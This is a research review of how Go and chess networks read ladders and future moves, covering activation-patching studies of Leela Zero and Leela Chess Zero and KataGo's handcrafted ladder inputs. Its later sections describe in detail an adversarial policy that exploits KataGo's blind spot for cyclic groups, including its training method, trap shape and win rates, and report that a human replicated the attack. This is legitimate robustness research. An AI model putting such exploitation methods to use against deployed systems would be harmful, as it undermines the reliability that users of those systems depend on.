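Du calls channel 118 a breaker indicator and warns against taking it for a ladder detector. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 barely changed. The channel responds to a stone in a certain place relative to other stones, whether or not a ladder could start there. Some other part of the network must detect the ladder and combine that with the signal from channel 118, but Du did not look for it.

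The dataset also favours the network. Du used only two starting lengths (the number of ladder moves already on the board) because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse. Someone who reads a ladder doesn't have this trouble, and a ladder that is already ten moves old is if anything easier for them, because there is less left to read. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games. That is a plausible explanation for the long ladders but not for the short ones, since players normally have to judge a ladder when it has only just begun.

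If channel 118 hardly depends on whether there is a ladder, these failures may well come from the part of the network that recognises ladders. Patching on boards with ladders of other lengths would show whether the channel still encodes the breaker there but later layers fail to use it.

### Is it a shortcut or a way of reading?

Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with "simple heuristics" and does not search internally. One reason is the early timing. The other is that Du's patching test found a few channels to be causally irrelevant to the ladder judgement, even though their plotted activations looked like a ladder being played out across the board. Without that test, the plots would probably have been taken as evidence of an internal search.

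The timing shows that the network cannot be replaying the ladder move by move. A breaker that takes four layers to reach is at least seven points away, or about 25 moves of play, but the network has applied only 11 convolutions by the end of layer 4.

It does not rule out a faster method. Since a ladder takes four moves to advance one point along the diagonal, a signal that starts at the breaker and moves back towards the ladder would cover four moves of play per convolution. This would arguably count as reading, since for a plain ladder it gives the same answer as playing out the moves, and people read ladders in much the same way.

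The two differ when more than one stone is in the ladder's path. The diagram shows the ladder from the start of this report, with the white breaker at K10 and an added black stone at H9.

```
    A B C D E F G H J K L
11  . . . . . . . . . . .
10  . . . . . . . . . O .
 9  . . . . . . . X . . .
 8  . . . . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . . . . .
 5  . . X . . . . . . . .
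 4  . . X O X . . . . . .
 3  . . . X . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . . . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . . . .
```

If White runs, the ladder climbs as before until White extends to H8 on move 15. The black stone at H9 takes away a liberty there, so Black plays J8 on move 16 and captures nine stones before White reaches K10. A rule that only checks for a white stone on the diagonal would misclassify this ladder as broken. A better rule would check for the nearest stone of either colour, and rules of this kind can be refined until they are correct for every ladder without complications.

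Du's results don't show how far along this scale Leela Zero is. Channel 118 would be a good place to test this, because one could place stones on and around the diagonal one at a time and watch the channel directly. Uberdude's proposal to move xela's breaker column by column would also work here, and the appeal of moves elsewhere on the board would not affect the result.

On present evidence, the mechanism is best described as a learned shortcut. The network has separate detectors for the four directions, the one that Du studied is active even when there is no ladder, and the network's judgement gets worse at unfamiliar lengths. A general procedure for reading ladders should have none of these features. The shortcut might still be quite accurate along the diagonal, and in that narrow sense it would be a compressed form of reading. Understanding the calculation in layers 0 to 3 would settle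 the question, but this is the part that Du could explain least.

### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in chess what Du had looked for and not found. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same principle as Leela Zero, also without search. Its network is a transformer, in which a mechanism called attention can carry information between any two squares in a single layer. From 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller, weaker network does not. Then they patched activations one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's piece will land on the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) often greatly lowered the odds of the correct first move. In layer 10, the average drop in odds would reduce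 a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A small classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same classifier on a network with random weights. They call this look-ahead rather than search because they tested only whether the network represents one line of play, not whether it compares several.

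In later work on the same network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) ext ends the finding to the fifth and even the seventh move, though the traces of the seventh are weak and seem close to the network's limit. In puzzles with two about equally good lines, disturbing the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. But the effects varied a great deal with the type of position. Some components mattered mainly when the line ended in checkmate, and others mainly when it didn't. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The same objection applies to the original study. A network that has learned a three-move combination as one pattern also needs to know whether the third move's square is available,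 so disturbing that square would hurt it as well.

Even when the look-ahead works, the network's final output does not always reflect it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off a policy after every layer and found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output favours another. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The network still represented the future moves, and disturbing those representations still lowered the probability of the winning move. But the final layers increasingly favour safe moves, and 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When they pushed the activations in layer 13 against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also failed some other puzzles that it had solved before, so the preference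 for safe moves is useful elsewhere.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training method caused the errors. On these puzzles, the search that produces the training data put 93% of its visits on the correct move, so training would have taught the network the right answer if such positions had come up. They most likely never did. Like Leela Zero's ladder mistakes, these errors can persist because self-play rarely produces the positions that would correct them.

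A newer Leela Chess Zero network shows something similar in a single position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's computation down into features that chess players can interpret, and examines a position where White can give checkmate in one move. The network gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper attributes the preference for the capture to features that put too much weight on defence. It offers this as a possible mechanism for blind spots, and one position can't support a much stronger claim.

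None of this contradicts Du, who chose a task that can be judged at a glance, while the chess researchers deliberately selected positions that are hard to solve that way. Leela Zero may well look ahead in other kinds of fights. The evidence for look-ahead in chess also fades around the seventh move, whereas a ladder with its breaker in the middle of the board takes more than 20 moves to resolve. Similar look-ahead in Go would stop far short of the breaker, so the network would still need a shortcut for the rest.

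### Other studies of Go networks

There is little interpretability research on Go by comparison, and most of it addresses different questions. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses 10,000 games with human commentary to train simple linear classifiers that predict, from the internal activations of two policy networks, which Go terms the commentary contains. If a classifier succeeds, the activations contain information related to the term, but the network may not use that information to choose moves, as Du's unused ladder channels illustrate.

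*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's value output into contributions from particular sets of stones. A fairly small number of sets accounts for the output, but most of them contain many stones, so they are hard to describe. The method identifies which combinations of stones matter for a position, but not where in the network the calculation happens.

The closest later work on ladders is the 2024 test on games from the Tygem server. Its conclusion was that AlphaZero-like programs struggle to recognise ladders fully, which looks less favourable than Du's clear contrast between boards with and without a breaker. The choice of test positions may explain much of the difference, because ladders from real games vary in length and have other stones around them, while Du generated the boards and kept to the lengths that the network handles well.

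Nobody seems to have repeated Du's patching on other Go networks. Du suggested applying it to earlier versions of Leela Zero to find when the ability appeared. xela's networks 116, 157 and 173 would be good candidates, since the breaker was within their range but their policy hardly reacted to it. Either they had no channel like 118 yet, or they had one that the later layers did not use. The second case would resemble the forgotten puzzles in chess. Du also thought KataGo worth comparing, but chose Leela Zero for the ladder study because KataGo's network receives ladder results as input and does not have to detect the breaker.

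## Giving the network ladder results as input: AlphaGo and KataGo

Ordinary code can play a ladder to its end and pass the result to the network together with the stones, as an input feature. AlphaGo did this in 2016, its successors dropped the idea, and KataGo brought it back.

### AlphaGo's two ladder features

Most of AlphaGo's inputs encode what the rules already imply, such as the colour of each stone, how long it has been on the board and how many liberties its group has. But one input gives the outcome of a ladder search, according to the AlphaGo paper's description, which a user quotes in MikeKyle's thread. Course notes from the University of Alberta list this input as two features. Ladder capture marks moves that capture a group in a ladder, and ladder escape marks moves that let a group escape from one.

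*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured the combined effect of the extra inputs. The policy network predicted 57.0% of the expert moves in a test set when it had all the inputs, and 55.7% when it had only the stones and the recent moves. The paper also found that small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger, so the 1.3-point difference may matter more than it seems. It is unknown how much of the difference came from the ladder features. Expert games are a poor test of those features because experts seldom start a ladder that fails or run from one that works.

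AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones and the colour to move. Silver and colleagues left out the ladder features because they wanted to show that a program can become superhuman without any knowledge of Go beyond the rules, not because the features had failed. They list everything their program starts with: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or mirroring a position doesn't change its value.

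AlphaGo Zero played well without ladder results as input. After 40 days of training it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, although Master had the handcrafted features of the version that played Lee Sedol. Master also began its training on human games, which may have held it back, so the match doesn't show that such features are useless.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo copied AlphaGo Zero's inputs, which left out ladder features. In MikeKyle's thread, the user dfan says this was partly because the projects wanted to confirm that others could reproduce DeepMind's result, and expects that both programs would get stronger if the features were restored. If dfan is right, the two programs made ladder mistakes partly because they were replicating AlphaGo Zero.

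### What KataGo's network receives

KataGo also learns only from self-play, but Wu did not insist on leaving out all knowledge of Go. Its network receives 18 board-sized grids of ones and zeros, plus ten numbers that describe things like the rules in force. Half of the grids hold basic facts: the stones, the edge of the board, the last five moves and the points where a repetition rule forbids a move. The other nine hold facts that a program has to compute:

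| Grids | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 3 | Stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties |
| 3 | Stones that the opponent can catch in a ladder now, one turn ago and two turns ago |
| 1 | Moves that catch an opposing group in a ladder |
| 2 | Each player's areas that stay safe even if that player passes every turn |

The three liberty grids mark groups with exactly one, two or three liberties and leave groups with four or more unmarked.

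Wu defines a ladder as a capture by consecutive ataris that the defender cannot escape. This includes both the long diagonal and short captures along the edge of the board.

In xela's corner, the black stone at F4 has two liberties, F5 and G4. KataGo's inputs mark the stone as capturable and G4 as the move that captures it when the ladder works, but mark neither when the breaker is on the board. Leela Zero's networks have to learn this distinction from their games, while KataGo's network receives it as input and only has to learn how to value a capturable stone.

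### How a ladder solver works

Ladder solvers are much older than neural Go programs. The University of Alberta's *GoLadder.cpp File Reference* documents one from Fuego, an open-source program that AlphaGo beat in its early tests. The function takes a board, a group and the player who moves first, and returns whether that group can be captured in a ladder. A simple solver of this kind follows three rules:

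1. If the group has three or more liberties, it has escaped. If it has one liberty and the attacker is to move, the attacker captures it.
2. If it has two liberties and the attacker is to move, the attacker fills one of them, which is atari. If the defender then escapes, the solver takes the move back and fills the other liberty instead. If the defender escapes from both ataris, the ladder fails.
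3. If the group is in atari and the defender is to move, the defender extends onto the last liberty or captures an adjacent attacking group that is itself in atari. The solver tries each option and returns to the first rule. The ladder works only if every option fails.

After White extends to D5 in the ladder from the start of this report, the solver can give atari at E5 or D6. If it tries E5 first, White goes to D6 and has three liberties, so the solver drops that line after two moves. It then tries D6, White runs to E5, and the solver faces the same choice one step further along the diagonal. Away from the edge, a wrong atari adds at most these two moves. The whole 58-move ladder therefore takes a little over a hundred positions at most, and the solver only counts liberties in each one. A tree search runs the network on every visit, and few of its visits reach the end of the ladder.

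With the white breaker at K10, the solver reaches move 21, finds that the group has three liberties, and backtracks to try the other atari at each earlier step. Those fail too, so it reports an escape. If there is also a black stone at H9, the solver plays J8 on move 16 and reports a capture. It needs no special rule for either case because it plays out the actual moves. Unlike the detectors that Du found in Leela Zero, it works equally well in all four directions and at any length.

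### Solving the ladder again in every position

Most of a search's visits go to positions several moves ahead, where new ladders have appeared and new stones may have broken old ones. Running the solver once, on the current position, would be enough only for a ladder that is already on the board and does not change.

In ez4u's test of Leela Zero, White starts a working ladder at G4 and Black answers far away at P15, a point in the ladder's path. A solver that ran only before P15 would mark the stone at F4 as capturable, and the mark would stay throughout the search, giving the network false information in every variation that contains P15. If the solver runs again after each move, the mark disappears as soon as P15 is on the board. The network also receives the marks from one and two turns ago, so it can detect that the last move changed the ladder. Wu's paper doesn't give a reason for including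 the earlier turns, but this seems a likely one.

Wu wrote in a forum discussion that a search without ladder inputs may solve a ladder in one variation but then has to start again in each of dozens or hundreds of others. A person reads the ladder once and rereads it only when a new stone could change the result. Wu knew of no good way to build this kind of memory into a search guided by a network. KataGo also repeats the work, but it uses a solver that is fast enough to run every time.

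Users in MikeKyle's thread disagreed about whether a ladder check would take too much computation. John Fairbairn argued that the check would rarely need to run because it matters only when a group is in atari. Tryss objected that the program would have to run it for every atari anywhere in the search. The program might then examine fewer positions in the same thinking time, and it was far from obvious that it would be stronger.

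ez4u's comparison in xela's thread, in which KataGo needed 252 visits for the P15 position, used version 1.3.3 with a 15-block network. Only three of the visits went to Q14, Leela Zero's mistaken choice. Since Leela Zero's mistake lay in its policy, this is where a ladder input should help most. The network can reject Q14 at once because the input shows that the black stone at F4 is no longer capturable.

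The comparison still covers only one position, and the two programs differ in many ways. KataGo has global pooling, a different training process and different training games. A fairer test would compare two KataGo networks, one trained with the ladder inputs and one without.

### What happened when Wu removed the features

Wu ran a similar experiment, but he removed more than the ladder inputs. He trained KataGo again for about two days with the same settings, but without the liberty, ladder and safe-area grids or the number that encodes whether the komi (the points White receives for moving second) and the board size are odd or even. He also switched off two minor rules that shorten the end of the game. The network still received the stones, the recent moves and the rules of the game as input. Wu then had networks from this run, the main run and several other reduced versions play about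 147,000 games against each other at 1,600 visits per move.

After the same amount of self-play computation, the full program was rated 1,329 Elo and the version without the Go-specific features was rated 1,168. With that 161-point gap, the full program would win about 72% of games between them. The full program had reached 1,168 with roughly two thirds of the computation. In the same experiments, removing global pooling lowered the rating by 176 points, and removing the predictions of the score and of each point's owner lowered it by 190. The Go-specific features thus mattered about as much as KataGo's other main improvements, though Wu stresses that they account for only a small part of its total gain in efficiency.

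The experiment doesn't show how many of the 161 points come from ladders, because nine grids, one number and two rules changed together. Wu also measured playing strength, not ladder mistakes. A set of ladder positions like the one Tian and colleagues used would be a better test. Training also lasted only two days, and with more time the version without the features might have learned some ladders on its own, as Leela Zero eventually did.

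Wu's test also does not settle the argument between Fairbairn and Tryss, because it did not count the time that the solver takes against the full program. Wu measured computation by the number and size of network evaluations and gave both sides the same number of visits in the test games.

### Teaching ladders to the network instead

Before KataGo, Wu tried several ways to get a network to handle ladders while training it to predict moves from human games. When he trained a network only to mark groups that a ladder could capture, three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders of up to about ten points, which is close to how far information can travel through that many blocks. Near that limit, the network's predictions became uncertain, especially for stones at the edge of the ladder's path.

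He then trained one network to do this and predict moves. It learned short captures along the edge but not long ladders, unless he gave the ladder task so much weight that the move predictions suffered. Supplying the ladder results as an input worked better than either, and the network then mostly handled ladders well.

Ladders are hard to compute, but Wu suspected that the move-predicting network also struggled partly because its training games did little to teach it to read them. A ladder usually works when strong players start it and usually fails when they run from it, so a network can predict their moves fairly well without taking account of the stones along the diagonal. xela made a similar guess about Leela Zero's self-play games.

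An intermediate option is to give the network the first stone along each diagonal and let it judge the ladder. In MikeKyle's thread, moha describes the rule that a network could learn from this, which is to compare the nearest stones on adjacent diagonals and see which comes first. The stones that can affect a plain ladder all lie in a band six points wide, so a few scans cover it. moha reports that a few people had hard-coded the scans with success, but names no program and gives no results.

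Wu built a learned version. It shifts each row of the board one step further than the row above, so that diagonals become columns:

```
a b c          a b c . .
d e f    ->    . d e f .
g h i          . . g h i
```

The points c, e and g, which lie on a diagonal of the left grid, form the middle column of the right one. The network can then compute a running average down or up each column, weighted so that the first stone dominates and empty points have little influence. Shifting the rows the other way covers the remaining two diagonal directions. With this addition, a network that Wu trained to mark ladders recognised some much longer than its convolutions could reach.

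The addition did not make a move-predicting network play ladders correctly, although the network's predictions improved slightly for reasons Wu could not identify. He thought the addition might help more in self-play, where failed ladders lose games. A scan only makes the breaker easier to find, and the network must still learn to use it. The solver's output already contains the answer.

### Ladders that KataGo still gets wrong

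Even when they received the solver's output, Wu's early networks sometimes ran from a working ladder or failed to capture in one. He blamed a lack of examples in professional games and expected self-play to fix this. He later wrote that, as far as he could tell, the bot with ladder inputs never misplayed common ladders.

Wu also noticed a drawback to giving the network ladder results. In rare positions, playing out a failing ladder is correct because the forcing moves capture something on the other side of the board. Lee Sedol won a famous game in a similar way. A bot given the result that the ladder fails searches it less, and is more likely to miss the idea than a bot given no ladder information. Wu accepted this because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times as common.

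In December 2021, sunshower's *KataGo Ladder Blindness* presented a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero in which KataGo wrongly relies on a ladder that appears a few moves later. The highest-rated 40-block network at the time still chose the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. An earlier KataGo network had no trouble with the position, so further training had apparently made the program worse at it. Wu replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, and that he would see whether the position could be useful in training.

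He did not describe the tactic, but the solver's rules allow such errors. In the solver's search, the defender can only extend or capture. A real defender can first make a threat elsewhere that places a stone in the ladder's path, and the solver accounts for that stone only once it is on the board. Until then, KataGo relies on its policy and search, as Leela Zero does. The inputs also omit captures in which the attacker sometimes leaves the group two liberties, since these are not ladders by Wu's definition.

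### Liberty counts and an early claim

Leela Zero also had trouble with liberties. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points to positions where it failed to detect that a large group was in atari. Wu explained on the forum that networks count liberties well for small groups but badly for large, sprawling ones. The liberties of a large group may lie far apart, and some of them touch several of its stones, so the network cannot just add up the liberties of each stone.

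Another user asked Wu whether liberty inputs would also help with ladders. He said they would not help significantly, because the groups in an unplayed ladder are small. The network has trouble connecting a distant stone with those groups across empty space.

For large groups, however, he wrote that blind spots about shortages of liberties "go away entirely, at least as far as I can tell" in a bot with liberty inputs, though the bot might still misjudge tactics or the status of a group.

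Wu made this claim before the attack on cyclic groups. KataGo already had liberty inputs when Wang and colleagues exploited it, and it still lost large rings that ran out of liberties. In the small ring at the start of this report, all sixteen white stones would carry the mark for one liberty, but if the ring had four liberties, they would carry no mark.

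## The attack that captures ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program far stronger than any human could still have a weakness that an opponent could use to win regularly. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. They learned that KataGo misjudges cyclic groups only after the adversary had begun to win by capturing them.

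### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights, called the victim, instead of against itself. It trained only on positions from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's moves rather than copy them.

During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. But it could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the resulting policy, which let its search predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent looks for the best reply. Suppose the adversary considers a trap that works unless KataGo answers at one particular point, and KataGo's policy gives that point 5%. An ordinary search would find the answer, send more and more visits to it, and give up on the trap. Wang and colleagues changed how the search descends the tree:

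$$\text{next move} = \begin{cases}\text{the move with the highest } PUCT(c) & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\ \text{a random draw from KataGo's policy} & \text{if KataGo is to move}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, 95% of the visits go to replies that fall for the trap. If the adversary's value output is accurate for the resulting positions, the trap's average value is about 95%, and the adversary plays it.

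This predicts KataGo well when KataGo plays without search. With search, KataGo may find the right reply even if its policy gives that move only a 5% probability. The researchers therefore also wrote a version that runs KataGo's entire search whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree. If the adversary makes 600 visits and KataGo 4,096, a single move takes roughly 2.5 million network evaluations, so they used this version only in small experiments.

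The adversary's network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, while the strongest KataGo network at the time, which the researchers call Latest, had 40 blocks and 256 channels. Training followed a curriculum because the adversary started from random weights, and a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent. The first victim was an early KataGo network with 6 blocks and no search. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, the researchers replaced the victim with a later network, going through nine others before reaching Latest. They then gave Latest 2 search visits per move and roughly doubled the number at each step up to 131,072, raising the required win rate to 75% for these steps.

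Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most 14% as much computation. It played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Most of the computation went into the last stages, in which KataGo used thousands of visits for every move.

An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers therefore patched KataGo to stop it from passing too early and trained the new adversary against the patched program.

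The adversary won in other ways before it found the ring attack. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from different stages of training and could find no pattern in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, often not a ring, and leaving many single stones around it for KataGo to capture. KataGo would then fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and lose both. KataGo played these games without search, but its network had the liberty inputs that Wu early on thought removed such blind spots.

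This first method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also began to fail against the weakest network in the curriculum. According to the expert, this network makes more defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happen to save the group. From about 270 million steps on, the adversary mostly built rings. Near 500 million steps, it started to consistently beat KataGo with search, when its traps began to lie more moves ahead.

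### The shape of the trap

The diagram shows a finished trap in a simplified form. X is Black, the victim, and O is White.

```
    A B C D E F G H J K L M N
10  . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 9  . . . . O O O . . . . . .
 8  . . . O O . O O O O . . .
 7  . . O X X X X X X X O . .
 6  . O O X O O O O O X O O .
 5  . O . X O . O . O X . O .
 4  . O O X O O O O O X O O .
 3  . . O X X X X X X X O . .
 2  . . . O O O O . O O . . .
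 1  . . . . . . O O O . . . .
```

The white group in the middle has two eyes, F5 and H5, so Black cannot capture it. Black's ring of twenty stones surrounds this group, and more white stones enclose the ring. The ring has no eyes and four liberties, F8, C5, L5 and H2. Playing on any of them does not help Black, because each leads only to white stones. White captures the ring by filling all four, and Black cannot capture any of the surrounding white stones in time, even by moving first. The capture moves twenty points from Black to White, so the score changes by at least forty.

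KataGo's liberty inputs don't mark a group with four liberties, so the network has to count this ring's liberties itself. By the time White has filled one and the mark for three appears, the ring has long been lost. To save it, Black had to act earlier, by breaking through the outer stones while they still had gaps or by keeping the inner group from living.

In real traps, the outer stones often have weak points, the ring may have liberties both inside and outside, and the inner stones don't have to be alive. If they aren't alive, Black can save the ring by capturing them and using the space for eyes, but only if Black does it in time.

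### One game

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens poorly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rises above 90% before move 10. A strong human in Black's position would also have a large advantage.

On move 20 the adversary starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that leaving the centre helps later, because KataGo is so strong there that it does not answer every white move in that area.

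On move 74 the adversary begins to use the apparently dead stones. Over about the next hundred moves, it surrounds Black's stones in the upper left and gets Black to connect them into a ring. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved this group with a move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo plays on for another 109 moves after that but never recovers.

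In most of the games that KataGo loses, its predicted chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games the estimate swings back and forth several times before it collapses. The adversary's own estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

### Win rates

The table shows how the adversary did against Latest. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

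| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against early passing | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The paper's abstract gives a win rate above 97% against KataGo at superhuman strength, based on 973 wins in 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary had trained against the patched program, which has a weakness the patch introduced: it is sometimes forced to play a damaging move where it should pass. A different adversary learned to win by exploiting that weakness, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo. The ring attack works against both versions, so it doesn't depend on the patch.

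At 10 million visits, KataGo searches nearly 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary. This takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the decline from 97% is too large to be explained that way.

The games are rarely close. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors work, shows a selection of games against the 10-million-visit KataGo on its website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary's wins there are by about 90 to 170 points, and its losses are by about 130 and 280. It gives up most of the board to build the ring, so it has little left if the capture fails.

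The researchers also wrote simpler programs that play random moves near the edge, fill the board in a spiral, or mirror KataGo's moves. Some of these won games against the unpatched KataGo when it played without search, but none did well once it had four visits per move. The ring-attack adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards but won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it built rings.

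### Why more search helps so little

With unlimited search, KataGo would eventually find every capture. To measure how much search it needs in practice, the researchers chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. The expert picked the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000, in seven at 250,000 and in eight at 500,000.

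In whole games, more search might help KataGo even if it judges rings no better, because it might build fewer of them or the adversary might predict its moves less accurately. In these ten fixed positions, the ring was already on the board and the adversary made no moves, so the improvement came from KataGo's search.

But the adversary's training had continued against opponents with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps changed. The expert compared 25 games won by the earlier version against KataGo at low visits with 25 won by the final version against KataGo at 10 million. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in the low-visit games and 8.4 moves after it in the high-visit games, where the gap was never less than five moves. The positions in the high-visit games were also more complicated. The researchers then took five games that KataGo had lost with a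 million visits per move and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win each one, but it chose a losing move in all five.

Two extra moves can matter this much because, as Wu noted, visits roughly follow the policy when all values are equal, and KataGo's value output here is close to 99% in every position along the line. Suppose that White needs four particular moves to reach the capture and that KataGo's policy gives each of them 5%. Then about one visit in 160,000 follows all four, whatever Black plays in between. If White needs a fifth such move, about one visit in 3.2 million follows all five. Real percentages vary, but each further move multiplies the search that KataGo needs.

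The search also has to find the capture more than once, because Black usually has many other replies, including forcing moves elsewhere that delay it. After the search refutes one reply, it tries the next, where the value output again starts near 99%. It has to find the capture in each of these variations before the average value of Black's losing move falls below that of the saving move. Wu had described the same wasted search in ladders. KataGo avoids it there with a ladder solver, but it has no solver for rings.

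Averaging doesn't correct the error, because the network overestimates the same ring in nearly every position that the search reaches. Leela Zero's network 116 failed on a ladder in a similar way, when a wrong value halfway along the diagonal kept its search from going further. That search would have had to follow a single line for another twenty moves. With a ring, the capture is often fewer than ten moves away, but many lines lead to it, and the network rates none of them as dangerous until almost the end.

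Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary does best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, so it doesn't win by searching deeper either. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but in five of those losses it had trapped a ring and then let it escape. The researchers replayed the last winning position from each of the five with a version of the adversary that runs KataGo's search inside its own search tree. This version found the winning move every time, using only 10 simulated KataGo visits in two positions and 100,000 in the hardest. The adversary's win rates against heavy search therefore probably understate how vulnerable KataGo is.

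### The attack against other programs

The researchers then ran the adversary, without further training, against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. The adversary's search still used KataGo's policy to predict every reply, so its predictions were often wrong.

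These rates are low, but they come from a program that plays badly. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, the paper's first author, points out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the 250 best in the world. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than that player, yet the adversary loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. It won its games against both programs by capturing rings.

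In the same discussion, Wu said he had set up test positions by hand and looked at the policy and value outputs of Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero. All three misjudged cyclic groups as badly as KataGo. Wu writes that a program's style may happen to make it harder or easier to lure into a ring, but he thinks the low win rates are mostly due to the adversary having trained only against KataGo, and that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would likely win consistently.

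The first evidence that Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese programs, were vulnerable was a video in which both misjudge positions with cyclic groups. Wang cautioned that a misjudged test position doesn't prove that an opponent can create such a position in a game. The final version of the paper reports that people had used the attack successfully against FineArt, ELF and Sai. A later part of FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* also lists Golaxy as vulnerable. The evidence is strongest for Leela Zero and ELF, where the researchers ran the games themselves under stated settings, and weakest for Golaxy.

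Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile used a similar training method to attack a private copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, this attacker won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Estimates of AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human.

### People who play the attack, and people who beat the adversary

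Kellin Pelrine, an author of the paper and its Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then tried the attack without a computer's help. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He got the following results, as FAR AI's *Human games* and the paper report:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, a newer network | 100,000 visits | won |
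| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the KGS server | normal online games | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | won at every handicap |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot that people could play on KGS at the time, and its operators had no connection with the researchers. In the one game that Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. A professional who started with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

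The results at 100,000 visits are single wins, so they don't establish a win rate. The scores against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and against the KGS bot are better evidence of the attack's reliability, although Leela Zero won a third of its games even at that lower setting.

In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring by filling its gap. KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. In one of the games on KGS, the ring could no longer be saved even though it still had several liberties. The bot resigned only after the ring was captured, nearly forty moves later.

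The LessWrong post describes the method step by step. The attacker makes a small group in the program's area, with barely enough room to live, and lets the program surround it. The attacker then loosely encircles the surrounding stones and starts to fill their liberties, even if an ordinary count suggests that the race is lost. Meanwhile, the program often plays small, safe moves elsewhere, as Go programs do when their estimates put them far ahead.

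The attack still takes skill, because the attacker has to keep the ring from breaking out, know which threats need an answer, and hold enough of the board that capturing the ring decides the game. But it does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves, which would stop working as soon as the program chose a different reply. Pelrine could adapt the plan to two different programs and to a board that already held nine enemy stones.

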